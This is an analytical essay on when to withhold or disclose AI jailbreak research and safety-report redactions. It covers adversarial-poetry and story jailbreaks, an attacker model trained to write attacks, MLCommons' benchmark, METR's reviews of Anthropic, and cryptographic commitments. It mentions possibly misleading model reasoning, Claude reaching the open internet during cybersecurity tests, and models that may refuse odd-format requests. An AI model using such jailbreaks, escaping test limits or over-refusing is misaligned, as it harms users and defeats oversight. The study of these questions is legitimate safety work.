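In November 2025 Icaro Lab, an Italian group with members from the safety organization DexAI and Sapienza University of Rome, reported that AI models often answer harmful requests phrased as poems. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tried 20 handcrafted poems on 25 models from nine companies and got unsafe answers 62 percent of the time. The rate ranged from zero for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to 100 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team published the rate for each model and the average rate across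 models for each type of request. It withheld the poems "to maintain safety" and printed a harmless verse about baking a cake instead.

Matteo Prandi, one of the researchers, told The Verge that the prompts were too dangerous to release, but that the poems were something "that almost everybody can do". Landymore reported both remarks in *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*, whose headline focused on the secrecy, much as press coverage of GPT-2 had. Both remarks can be true if the danger comes from having wording that someone has already tested.

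The lab took a similar approach two months later with a second attack, which used short stories. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) withheld the prompts and the models' answers, and offered access case by case at the lab's discretion. They considered their description sufficient for qualified professionals to reproduce the setup, but apparently wanted to avoid equipping unskilled readers.

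In *ADVERSA* (March 2026), independent researcher Owiredu-Ashley had one AI model attack three others in conversations of up to ten rounds, and 4 of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack prompts and the descriptions of two of the five harmful goals, reasoning that exact wording could help attackers "without commensurate research benefit". Researchers could request the full materials.

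However, Owiredu-Ashley released the rest of the system, including the attacker model that wrote the prompts. Anyone who can run that model can generate new ones. It needs expensive hardware (the study used four data-center processors), so it is of little use to a casual troublemaker, but a group with a modest budget could run it. If the worry was that ready-made attacks help bad actors, releasing the attacker model called for at least as much caution as releasing the few prompts that worked.

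### Controlled access at MLCommons

MLCommons, a consortium that builds shared tests for AI systems, published its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. The benchmark gives a model the same harmful requests twice, first plainly and then rewritten with a jailbreak. Across eight models with downloadable weights, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08 percent without a jailbreak to 18.65 percent with one. Maple and colleagues call this difference the "Resilience Gap".

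| Material | What the public gets | What MLCommons keeps for authorized reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Broad categories | The specific attacks, the rewritten prompts and the code |
| Results | A grade and a gap for each model, and averages across models for each hazard and attack category | Each model's results by hazard and by attack category |
| Scoring | The rubric, the stages of the process and the measured error rates | The models that do the scoring, their prompts and their thresholds |

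MLCommons used only attacks that others had already found, so disclosing them would be less hazardous than disclosing new ones. Its second reason for secrecy is to keep the test usable. This probably explains more of the secrecy than the risk of misuse does, at least for attacks that are easy to find in the literature.

When deciding which results to publish, MLCommons assumed that publication could not be undone and considered the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. One factor was whether attackers in a given field mainly lack information or materials. MLCommons expects never to publish more than averages across models for weapons of mass harm, where specialized knowledge is the main barrier.

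MLCommons reached a different conclusion about child sexual exploitation, although that is the one category whose content has no lawful purpose. Child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help organizations that respond to such abuse, so MLCommons plans to publish them in later versions. It withheld them this time because they weren't accurate enough. A member organization had suggested including margins of error with results this sensitive, but MLCommons could not yet calculate proper ones. Its automatic scoring still made too many mistakes, and it had only 24 starting prompts per hazard.

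That is an unusually informative explanation. Without it, readers would probably have assumed that every missing number was a dangerous one.

### Telling the developer first

A developer that hears about a jailbreak privately can sometimes fix it quickly. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI announcement, describes two security flaws that testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in ChatGPT Agent. The testers built an attack that got past the agent's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

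Owiredu-Ashley notified none of the three companies whose models had failed, reasoning that the general approaches were already well known and the study had found no new technical vulnerability. This is a weak reason. Claude Opus 4.6 complied fully in the first round of two out of five conversations, and Anthropic could have used those prompts to improve its safeguards whether or not the approach was new. If the wording was risky enough to keep from the public, Owiredu-Ashley should have reported it to the companies, which would have taken little effort.

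Such silence seems to be common. None of the 80 papers that Lent and colleagues examined reported any coordinated disclosure. Many of the papers attacked old models, or ones the researchers had trained themselves, so often nobody had much reason to fix anything. But the papers on newer commercial models didn't report any either. Lent and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on extracting part of a commercial model as a better example. The researchers told OpenAI first and published after it had responded.

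The size of these studies is a further obstacle. Researchers gain credit for testing many models, but they need to talk separately with a person at each developer. A team in Icaro Lab's position would have to manage nine conversations at once, and each developer would probably have a different idea of how long a fix should take.

### How long should a prompt stay secret?

Researchers can choose among several rules, which differ mainly in who decides when the secrecy ends.

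| Rule | Who learns first | When the public may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from Lent and colleagues | The developer, or the platform that hosts an open model | 60 to 90 days after the report |
| The Frontier Model Forum's private tier, written for biological testing | Those who need the information to make a decision | After a fix, or after a set period such as 12 months |
| A bug bounty with confidentiality terms | The company that pays the bounty | When the company agrees, if it ever does |

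Sixty days is plenty of time for a fix like the one in ChatGPT Agent, but it may be far too short if the company has to retrain a model. Lent and colleagues say retraining can be prohibitively expensive and might not remove the problem.

Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026, so a prompt published after twelve months would often concern a model that few people still use. Publishing it would then be fairly safe, unless the prompt also works on the replacement. The company should test for this before the secrecy expires, which no one else can easily do.

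Hall and colleagues explain that bug bounties offer outsiders money or perks for reporting flaws. Bounties reward finders without requiring them to publish. But if the terms forbid publication indefinitely, the company faces little outside pressure to fix a jailbreak when the fix is expensive. The company may also want to keep the finding quiet because the US government imposed export controls over a jailbreak of Fable 5. Allowing publication after a fixed period could avoid most of these problems.

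All three rules suit a particular prompt better than a class of attack. A company can block one poem in a day but can't easily block every poem, and Bisconti and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that defenses that look for known patterns probably can't exhaust the supply of such disguises. If no one expects a complete fix, waiting for one would mean keeping the whole class secret indefinitely. This is why Icaro Lab's compromise makes sense. Developers in general learn what kind of weakness to work on, while the prompts stay out of circulation.

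### How much work does a finished prompt save?

The case for hiding prompts depends on how hard they are to recreate. Federico Pierucci of Icaro Lab said in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that the team had no specialist writer ("Maybe we were terrible poets") and that a person could in principle rewrite a harmful request in countless ways. The researchers also had an AI model turn 1,200 standard test requests into verse. The verse versions got unsafe answers 43 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the prose originals. By December, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) had applied the idea to Portuguese without access to the original prompts.

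Attackers may not need a new class of attack. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, released the results of a covert test. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each produced usable plans for a violent attack in under 12 hours. Their safeguards reacted, but the testers got around them with "common" techniques. (GAO also withheld some details by labeling the results A to D, so readers can't match a plan to a company.) While familiar methods still work this well, keeping a new one secret provides fairly little protection.

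Still, Icaro Lab's figures suggest that a carefully made prompt is worth something to an attacker, and that its value depends on the target.

| Model | Success with machine-written verse | Success with the withheld poems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5% | 35% |

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker using machine-written verse would need about 18 attempts on average against Claude Opus 4.1, but about 3 with poems as good as the withheld ones. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the averages would be 1.5 and 1. The comparison is rough because the two sets of poems contained different requests. It may also understate the value of the withheld poems, since the machine conversion used five of them as examples.

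Having to make extra attempts hinders an attacker. GAO's testers had requests refused, answers deleted and accounts suspended during theirs. A reliable prompt spares a novice most of these failures, which are also the company's best chance to notice that something is wrong. Withholding prompts therefore helps most when a well-defended model faces unskilled attackers, and very little when almost any poem can jailbreak the model.

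Lent and colleagues worry that withholding attack code hurts defenders more than criminals. They argue that criminals will always find time to rebuild an attack from its description, while defenders are busy and need working code to test their own systems. They recommend releasing such code when appropriate, and want researchers who decide it is too dangerous to release to ask whether they should publish the attack at all.

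That test is useful, but it is too strict if researchers assume the public is the only possible audience. A team can give the working prompts to the developers and to security staff who ask for them, and give everyone else the description. Defenders then lose little time, and a novice still has to work out the prompts. This depends on the team answering requests promptly and on fair terms, which is hard to guarantee when one laboratory decides who gets access.

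### Models that nobody can repair

All eight models in the MLCommons benchmark have downloadable weights, so no company can repair every copy. Lent and colleagues still advise researchers to alert the model's publisher or the website that hosts it, which may protect people who download it later. But if researchers waited for the copies already in use to be fixed before releasing a jailbreak prompt, they would never release it.

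People who have a model's weights can often do without a jailbreak, which weakens the case for keeping such prompts secret for good, even though there is no repair. Owiredu-Ashley built the attacker for *ADVERSA* by training a downloadable Llama model to write attacks that ordinary models refuse to write. The training took about ten hours on a single processor, and the resulting model still refused occasionally. Hiding prompts will not stop a skilled group from making an unrestricted model this way. Secrecy matters more for people who can't retrain a model, or who use an open model through somebody else's website or app.

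### Results that nobody can repeat

Withholding prompts also makes a study harder to check. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reproduces a review of a paper whose main contribution was a collection of jailbreaks. The reviewer could find only part of the data and thought the rest should have been included. The attacks on biology questions were apparently missing, probably because they were hazardous, though the reviewer doesn't give a reason. The reviewer also asked for the failed attempts, so that other researchers could analyze them or train defenses on them.

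The objection is stronger than a general appeal to openness because the headline number in a jailbreak study depends on someone's judgment of what counts as an unsafe answer. Icaro Lab used three AI models with public weights as judges so that others could repeat the scoring, and human reviewers checked a sample. But outsiders can't rescore the answers behind the 62 percent figure because they have neither the poems nor the answers. Maple and colleagues found that the AI judges in their own benchmark tended to label safe answers as unsafe. Bisconti and colleagues knew of this tendency but thought their scoring was cautious enough to make 62 percent an underestimate, which readers can't verify.

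Published totals do help readers catch some mistakes. The text of the poetry paper gives a success rate of 45 to 55 percent against Anthropic's models, but the paper's table gives 10, 35 and 45 percent, so either the text or the table is wrong.

The short-story paper contains a more serious ambiguity. Bisconti and colleagues describe 40 stories and report an average success rate of 71.3 percent, but that figure is labeled in one table's caption as the average for the ten best-performing prompts. If the caption is correct and the other 30 stories all failed, the average across all 40 would be about 18 percent. That is an extreme case, and the caption may be a mistake. Publishing the results for each story would resolve the ambiguity without revealing any part of the prompts.

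In the MLCommons results, three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. They might be unusually robust, they might have misunderstood the rewritten prompts, or they might refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, regardless of its content. The last would be a problem for ordinary users who write in odd formats. Other researchers could probably tell which explanation is right by comparing the prompts with the answers, but they need MLCommons' permission to do so.

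Outsiders can still repeat the general design by writing their own poems, trying them on the same models and checking whether verse works better than prose. This tests whether the class of attack is real, which is the claim that matters most for safety, but it can't confirm the exact success rate. Even the original *ADVERSA* setup wouldn't produce the same prompts twice, because the attacker model's output varies from run to run. Owiredu-Ashley also ran only one conversation for each pairing of goal and model.

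Some benchmarks are a compromise between full publication and secrecy. Maple and colleagues mention SORRY-Bench, which controls access to its data and issues it in numbered versions, and JBDistill, which generates fresh prompts so that developers can't train on the old ones. Publishing only the prompts on milder subjects, such as defamation, would still be risky. Icaro Lab found that verse worked for every kind of request it tried, so an attacker could keep a prompt's form and change its subject.

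Researchers could also release the prompts later, once the tested models are out of use. But when a company retires a model that runs only on its own servers, people outside the company usually lose access and can no longer test the prompts on it. Researchers who plan a delayed release should therefore save every answer the models gave, so that others can at least score those answers again.

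## How can outsiders check what has been withheld?

Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether a missing passage describes a way around a safeguard or a mistake that would embarrass the company. They depend on the reasons the company gives, on reviewers who have read the full version, and on laws that require the company to keep the original. A few cryptographic tools also let a company prove certain facts about a document without publishing it.

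### Anthropic's two grounds for redaction

Anthropic's first report on the risks from its own models, a pilot finished in October 2025, covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, as well as commercially sensitive text with too little public benefit to justify revealing it. Only the commercial ground takes public benefit into account, so on the wording alone, Anthropic could remove a passage that added slightly to misuse risk however much the public would learn from it. By its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic had dropped the word "directly", which makes the misuse ground slightly wider.

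The pilot report marked each redaction where it occurred, but gave its reasons only in general terms. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gives a specific reason for each of its five redactions in a footnote. Four footnotes cite intellectual property and one cites public safety, so by Anthropic's own account, most of what it withheld from that document was business information.

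METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the passages Anthropic withheld from its sabotage risk report and checked the reasons given for withholding them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found those reasons mostly accurate. One of the four passages labeled "intellectual property" contained none, though it was commercially sensitive, and the public safety passage also concerned Anthropic's own operational security. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

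Other gaps have no useful explanation. The table of contents in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists one appendix only as redacted, without a title. It comes just before an appendix on protecting model weights, so a reader might guess that it is about security. The numbering also jumps from section 4.5.2.7 to section 4.5.2.9, which is probably a clerical error, but a reader can't rule out a missing section.

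Anthropic has since tightened its policy and must now disclose any redactions in its public risk reports, according to a news item on the brokerage site Webull. This rule should resolve cases like the missing section number, but it doesn't cover awkward facts that a company leaves out of the draft in the first place.

### What METR saw and what it could say

For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave the full text to its internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team and to METR, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. Technical employees could also read the full text, which is a modest safeguard because they could object to a misleading redaction.

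METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the passages redacted from Anthropic's report as technical details about filtering data, training models, differences between models and internal research. METR considered the scope of the redactions, whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them, whether they struck a reasonable balance with the public interest, and whether the hidden text mattered to any of its disagreements with Anthropic. It judged the redactions justified overall.

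The last criterion probably helps readers most, because it shows them which gaps to worry about. METR found that only the passages comparing Claude Opus 4 with the models before and after it were material to its assessment. These included estimates of "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public note that it had shared such an estimate. METR could not directly verify the figures, so on this point its review shows that the evidence exists and looked reasonable to METR, but not that it is correct.

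METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including several about whether training could have made the model's written reasoning misleading. Anthropic first answered that the relevant training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR would have missed this if it had only checked the redactions. It published the list but could not publish the answers. It also wanted to ask the same questions of employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

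METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports several times since, on varying terms.

| METR review | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the review | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | All redacted text, and answers to its questions | Review before publication | No changes |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Five redacted passages, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and a general veto | METR reworded one minor point |
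| Automated research section, spring 2026 | An additional private document | Redaction and a general veto | Neither used |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal version of the August report | Redaction and a general veto | Neither used |
| Pace of AI research, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and interviews | Redaction of any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

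Reviewers may soften their work if they know a company can block it, even if the company never does. Anthropic reduced this risk in early 2026 by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had failed to appear. METR said in both spring reviews that it wanted future agreements to cover redactions only.

### An error that involved no hazard

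A check on redactions may cover little of what a developer withholds. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that this section contained no specific redactions for METR to judge. Anthropic relied on evidence it had summarized but not published, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR had seen the five redacted passages in the earlier sabotage report, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the unpublished evidence in this one.

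Anthropic surveyed 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them initially gave answers that suggested a higher risk. After following up with those five, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) wrote in the summary of its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

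Publishing the correct count would not have helped attackers or competitors. The survey form had a bigger flaw. Its most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so sixteen such answers are consistent with any risk from almost zero to almost 50 percent. METR eventually agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but mainly because of outside evidence, such as its own tests and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research.

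### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's next Risk Report ran to 186 pages and contained several unflattering disclosures. A blog post about its security content, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), pointed out an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was moderately reassured by how much the company had volunteered, but only on the presumption that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of the public version cannot test that presumption. Voluntary disclosures are some evidence of honesty, but a company that wanted to hide one serious problem could also disclose several smaller ones.

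Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes one incident only in redacted form. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude read the full account and gave a judgment on it. The report's contents list shows that it includes a review by Claude. Claude may well spot errors, but Anthropic trains it and decides what to show it, so its opinion can't replace an outsider's. The Next Web adds that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can now demand an outside audit of these reports but had not done so. Mowshowitz thought the Trust should at least demand one next time.

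METR later compared part of the public report with the private version and found that Anthropic sounded more certain in the public one (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

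The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but the private version included a doubt missing from the public one. It is hard to see how publishing that doubt could help anyone build a weapon or reveal a training method to a rival. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by mid-July.

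### Embedded assessors

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would study this information and publish their reasoning and conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up the veto but kept the right to make narrow redactions.

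These terms did not yet apply to everything METR published that month. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier agreement and saw only the internal version of the August report. They called their review relatively lightweight. METR describes the terms at the top of each document, which helps because a reader who had just heard about the embedded team could easily have assumed this review had much deeper access.

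METR studied how fast AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and holding about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

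METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

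Losing this evidence matters more than usual because much of it was ambiguous. METR says it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were quite unsure what to make of it. One competent reader can report fairly well on hidden evidence that clearly supports a conclusion, but if the evidence is ambiguous, the public also loses the chance for other experts to interpret it differently.

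Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial reason, but Brinsa notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry in September to slow down, so the company could also sincerely consider faster rivals a danger. METR's description of the missing evidence doesn't show which motive mattered more. Going by the reason Anthropic gave, the redactions were not meant to stop anyone from building a weapon or carrying out an attack.

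OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, states at the top that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. The same kind of statement in the new assessments would let readers compare them.

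### What makes an attestation informative?

*STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts attestations in place of sensitive details, so companies don't have to choose between publishing hazardous information and asking for blind trust. But readers would learn very little from a bare statement that someone "reviewed the omitted material."

A better statement might read like this invented example: "We read all twelve scenarios and the model's full answers. We agree that eight contain hazardous detail. The company withheld the other four to keep the test usable. The answers support the published ratings, except in one case where we would have rated the model higher." Each sentence narrows down what the missing material could contain, and none describes a pathogen. METR's reviews come close to this when they separate the reasons for a redaction from its effect on the conclusion.

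Readers also need to know how independent the reviewer was. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR took no payment for its November study, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Access can create dependence even without money, because an evaluator who hopes to keep it has some reason to stay on good terms with the company. When METR agreed to investigate incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic gave it wide access and let employees share confidential information. But the first agreement ran for only eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed.

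Anthropic's updated policy also lets it divide the unredacted material among several outside reviewers. This limits how much any one of them could leak, and it could bring in people with the right expertise for each part. But it also makes contradictions between passages harder to find. If two hidden passages contradict each other and Anthropic assigns each passage at random to one of three reviewers, the chance that the same reviewer sees both is only one in three. Giving one person access to everything, even briefly, would solve most of this problem.

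Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2 and is now policy chief at Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes, citing TechCrunch. An embedded team can read a great deal, but if nobody else can repeat its work, the public has to trust the team instead of the company. That is still an improvement when the team has less to gain from a favorable result.

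### Redaction rules in law

Three sets of rules govern what large developers may cut from published safety documents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from 2025 and binds only the companies that sign it.

| Rules | Permitted grounds | Duty to explain | Duty to keep or share the original |
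|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with other laws | Describe the character of the redaction and its justification, as far as the underlying concern allows | Keep it for five years |
| RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025 | Public safety, trade secrets, the privacy of employees or customers, and information that other laws protect | None | Keep it while the model is in use and for five years afterward, and let state officials see it |
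| EU code | Keeping safeguards effective, and protecting sensitive commercial information | None for the public summary | Give it to the EU's AI Office, and keep records for ten years |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it largely on California's model, so its final redaction rules should work much like California's.

In California, companies must tell the public roughly what they have withheld and why, but the state doesn't automatically receive the missing text. The EU code requires companies to give the regulator a full model report unless national security law forbids it. However, a company could comply with the code while publishing a summary that gives no sign that anything is missing. Combining the two duties would give outsiders an explanation and let an authority check it.

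The California wording is also narrower than Anthropic's commercial ground for redaction. By legal definition, a trade secret must be valuable because others don't know it, and its owner must make reasonable efforts to protect it. "Commercially sensitive" could cover a fact that would merely make the company look bad to customers. If trade secrecy had been the only ground available, the passage that METR found to contain no intellectual property might not have qualified. SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which matters when a company redacts the evidence but publishes the conclusion.

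Nobody routinely checks these redactions, whereas trained government reviewers decide what to remove from classified documents. The copy kept for five years becomes useful mainly if a whistleblower, an incident or a lawsuit gives officials a reason to ask for it. Legislators can also send companies questions by letter, which can't compel an answer but does put an omission on record. In a follow-up letter about the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the Office of Rep. Casar asked again whether anyone had noticed anomalous activity before July 23, which the company's first reply had not addressed.

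### Proving later that a finding existed

A company that withholds a finding can use a cryptographic hash to prove later that it had the finding all along. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. The same document always gives the same hash, and even a slight change gives a very different one. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to work backward from the hash to the text, or to find two texts with the same hash.

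The procedure has five steps:

1. The company writes up the finding and adds a long random string to the document.
2. It calculates the hash of the whole file.
3. It publishes the hash somewhere with a reliable date, and keeps the file private.
4. When the danger has passed, it publishes the file, including the random string.
5. Anyone can calculate the hash again. If it matches, the company had exactly this file on the earlier date.

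The random string prevents readers from guessing what the file contains. If the file contained only the name of a pathogen, a reader could hash each name on a list of a thousand pathogens and see which one matched. With a long random string in the file, the reader would also have to guess the string, which is impossible in practice.

The digital fingerprints that Carlini and colleagues published for Mythos Preview's unpatched findings were hashes of this kind. For a software flaw, step 4 can naturally follow the patch. For a hazardous biological finding, there may never be a suitable time for step 4, and the public can learn almost nothing from an unopened hash.

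Even when a company reveals the file behind a published hash, the match proves only that the file existed when the hash was published. The file may still contain a mistake. A dishonest company could also publish hashes of ten contradictory forecasts and later reveal only the one that came true, so readers should ask to see all the forecasts.

Hashes could make attestations and retention laws more useful. If Anthropic published a hash of the full version of each risk report, METR could confirm that this was the file it had reviewed. If a court obtained the retained copy four years later, it could check that nobody had altered it. Hashing each redacted passage separately would let the company disclose one passage for others to verify without disclosing the rest. Neither step would reveal anything hazardous, and both would cost almost nothing.

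### Proving a claim without revealing the method

A zero-knowledge proof goes further, because it can show that a claim is true while the evidence stays secret. The standard teaching example is a map that someone claims to have colored with three colors so that no two neighboring regions match. For a large map this can be extremely hard to do. The person who knows a solution, called the prover, can convince a skeptic as follows:

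1. The prover randomly swaps the colors around, for example turning every red region blue and every blue region red. The solution remains valid.
2. The prover publishes a separate hash for each region's color, with a random string in each.
3. The skeptic picks any one border on the map.
4. The prover reveals the colors and random strings of the two regions on either side. The skeptic checks them against the hashes and confirms that the colors differ.
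5. They repeat the process many times, and the prover swaps the colors afresh each time.

In each round the skeptic sees only two different colors, chosen at random, and so learns nothing about the overall solution. But a prover without a valid solution must have at least one bad border, and the hashes prevent the prover from changing colors after the skeptic has chosen. On a map with 100 borders, the skeptic has at least a 1 percent chance of catching the lie in each round. A liar's chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

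Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in 1986 that any claim with evidence a computer can check efficiently can be turned into a map-coloring puzzle of this kind, so it can be proved without revealing the evidence. Modern versions need no back-and-forth, so the prover can post a single file for anyone to verify. A security researcher could prove, for instance, that some input gives an attacker control of a particular version of a program, without revealing the input.

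In March 2026, Google researchers reported a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. They withheld the quantum circuits, which amount to the attack's instructions, and published a zero-knowledge proof that they had circuits of the stated size that did the necessary calculation. Readers could verify that claim without trusting Google. They still had to judge for themselves how soon anyone could build a machine to run the circuits, because that depends on engineering.

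Jailbreaks are a harder case. In principle, a researcher with access to a model's weights could prove that a secret prompt made the model produce an answer that an automatic judge scored as unsafe. The proof would have to cover every step of the model's computation, which still takes a great deal of computing power for a large model, and the result would be only as reliable as the judge. The method mostly fails for biology because no program can confirm that a laboratory protocol works, so an expert has to read the protocol or somebody has to try it.

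## How does the born-secret doctrine work, and does it reach AI models?

AI companies decide for themselves whether a finding is too dangerous to publish, but the US Atomic Energy Act treats nearly all information about how to design, make or use nuclear weapons as secret until the government releases it. Officials have long read the Act to include ideas that private citizens work out on their own. Under this reading, called the "born secret" or "born classified" doctrine, information can be secret before anyone in government knows about it. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the doctrine could apply to the text AI models produce, and perhaps to the models themselves.

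### How nuclear research became secret

Physicists began withholding nuclear research before any government asked them to. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and within months Leo Szilard was urging colleagues to keep related results from Nazi Germany. By June 1940 a committee of American scientists was screening papers on fission, according to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. One paper the committee held back reported that graphite was excellent for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists measured the same property, got the wrong answer, and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity.

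The absence of published papers also became an attention hazard, because it revealed that the research was secret. In early 1942 a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed that the leading American names had vanished from the journals. He inferred that the United States had made nuclear research secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb without delay. The story appears in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the fullest official account of the doctrine.

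After the war, Senator Brien McMahon's first bill on atomic energy would have left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information". Congress found that line hard to draw, and news in early 1946 of Soviet spying made it more cautious. The Act that became law that August created a category called Restricted Data. Congress replaced the Act in 1954 so that private companies could build reactors, but kept the category almost unchanged.

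### What counts as Restricted Data

The 1954 Act defines Restricted Data as "all data" on three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

The only exception is data the government has declassified or removed from the category. The definition applies regardless of who produced the data, how secret they were before, or how much harm they could do, so it covers a harmless remark about a warhead as well as a blueprint for one.

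Ordinary classified information starts out public and becomes secret when an official decides that it should.

| | Ordinary classified information | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A president's executive order | An Act of Congress |
| When secrecy begins | When an authorized official classifies it | When someone creates it |
| Private research | Generally exempt, unless the government acquires an interest in it | Included, on the government's reading |
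| If officials do nothing | It stays public | It stays secret |

Officials can release Restricted Data only if they find that publication poses no "undue risk to the common defense and security". That test, in the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, is looser than the 1946 test, which allowed publication only if it would not adversely affect security at all. Quist explains that the new wording lets officials accept a small risk for the sake of science and industry. The law also requires them to keep reviewing what could be released.

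Information can also leave the category without becoming public. If it mainly concerns the military use of weapons, the energy and defense departments can agree to move it to a second category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, it remains secret, but soldiers can see it with ordinary military clearances.

In practice, officials have released whole subjects from classification at a time. In August 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear program, released most physical and biological research that did not involve fission, weapons or the heaviest elements. In 1956 its general manager told Congress that new work in a released subject was not born classified. But 1998 regulations from the Energy Department, which had taken over this role, let officials classify new information in a released subject if it has not spread widely.

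### Penalties and injunctions

The penalties depend on what a person knew or intended. The current figures come from *Communication of Restricted Data* and *Disclosure of Restricted Data* in the U.S. Code.

| Conduct | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison, or a shorter term, a $100,000 fine, or both |
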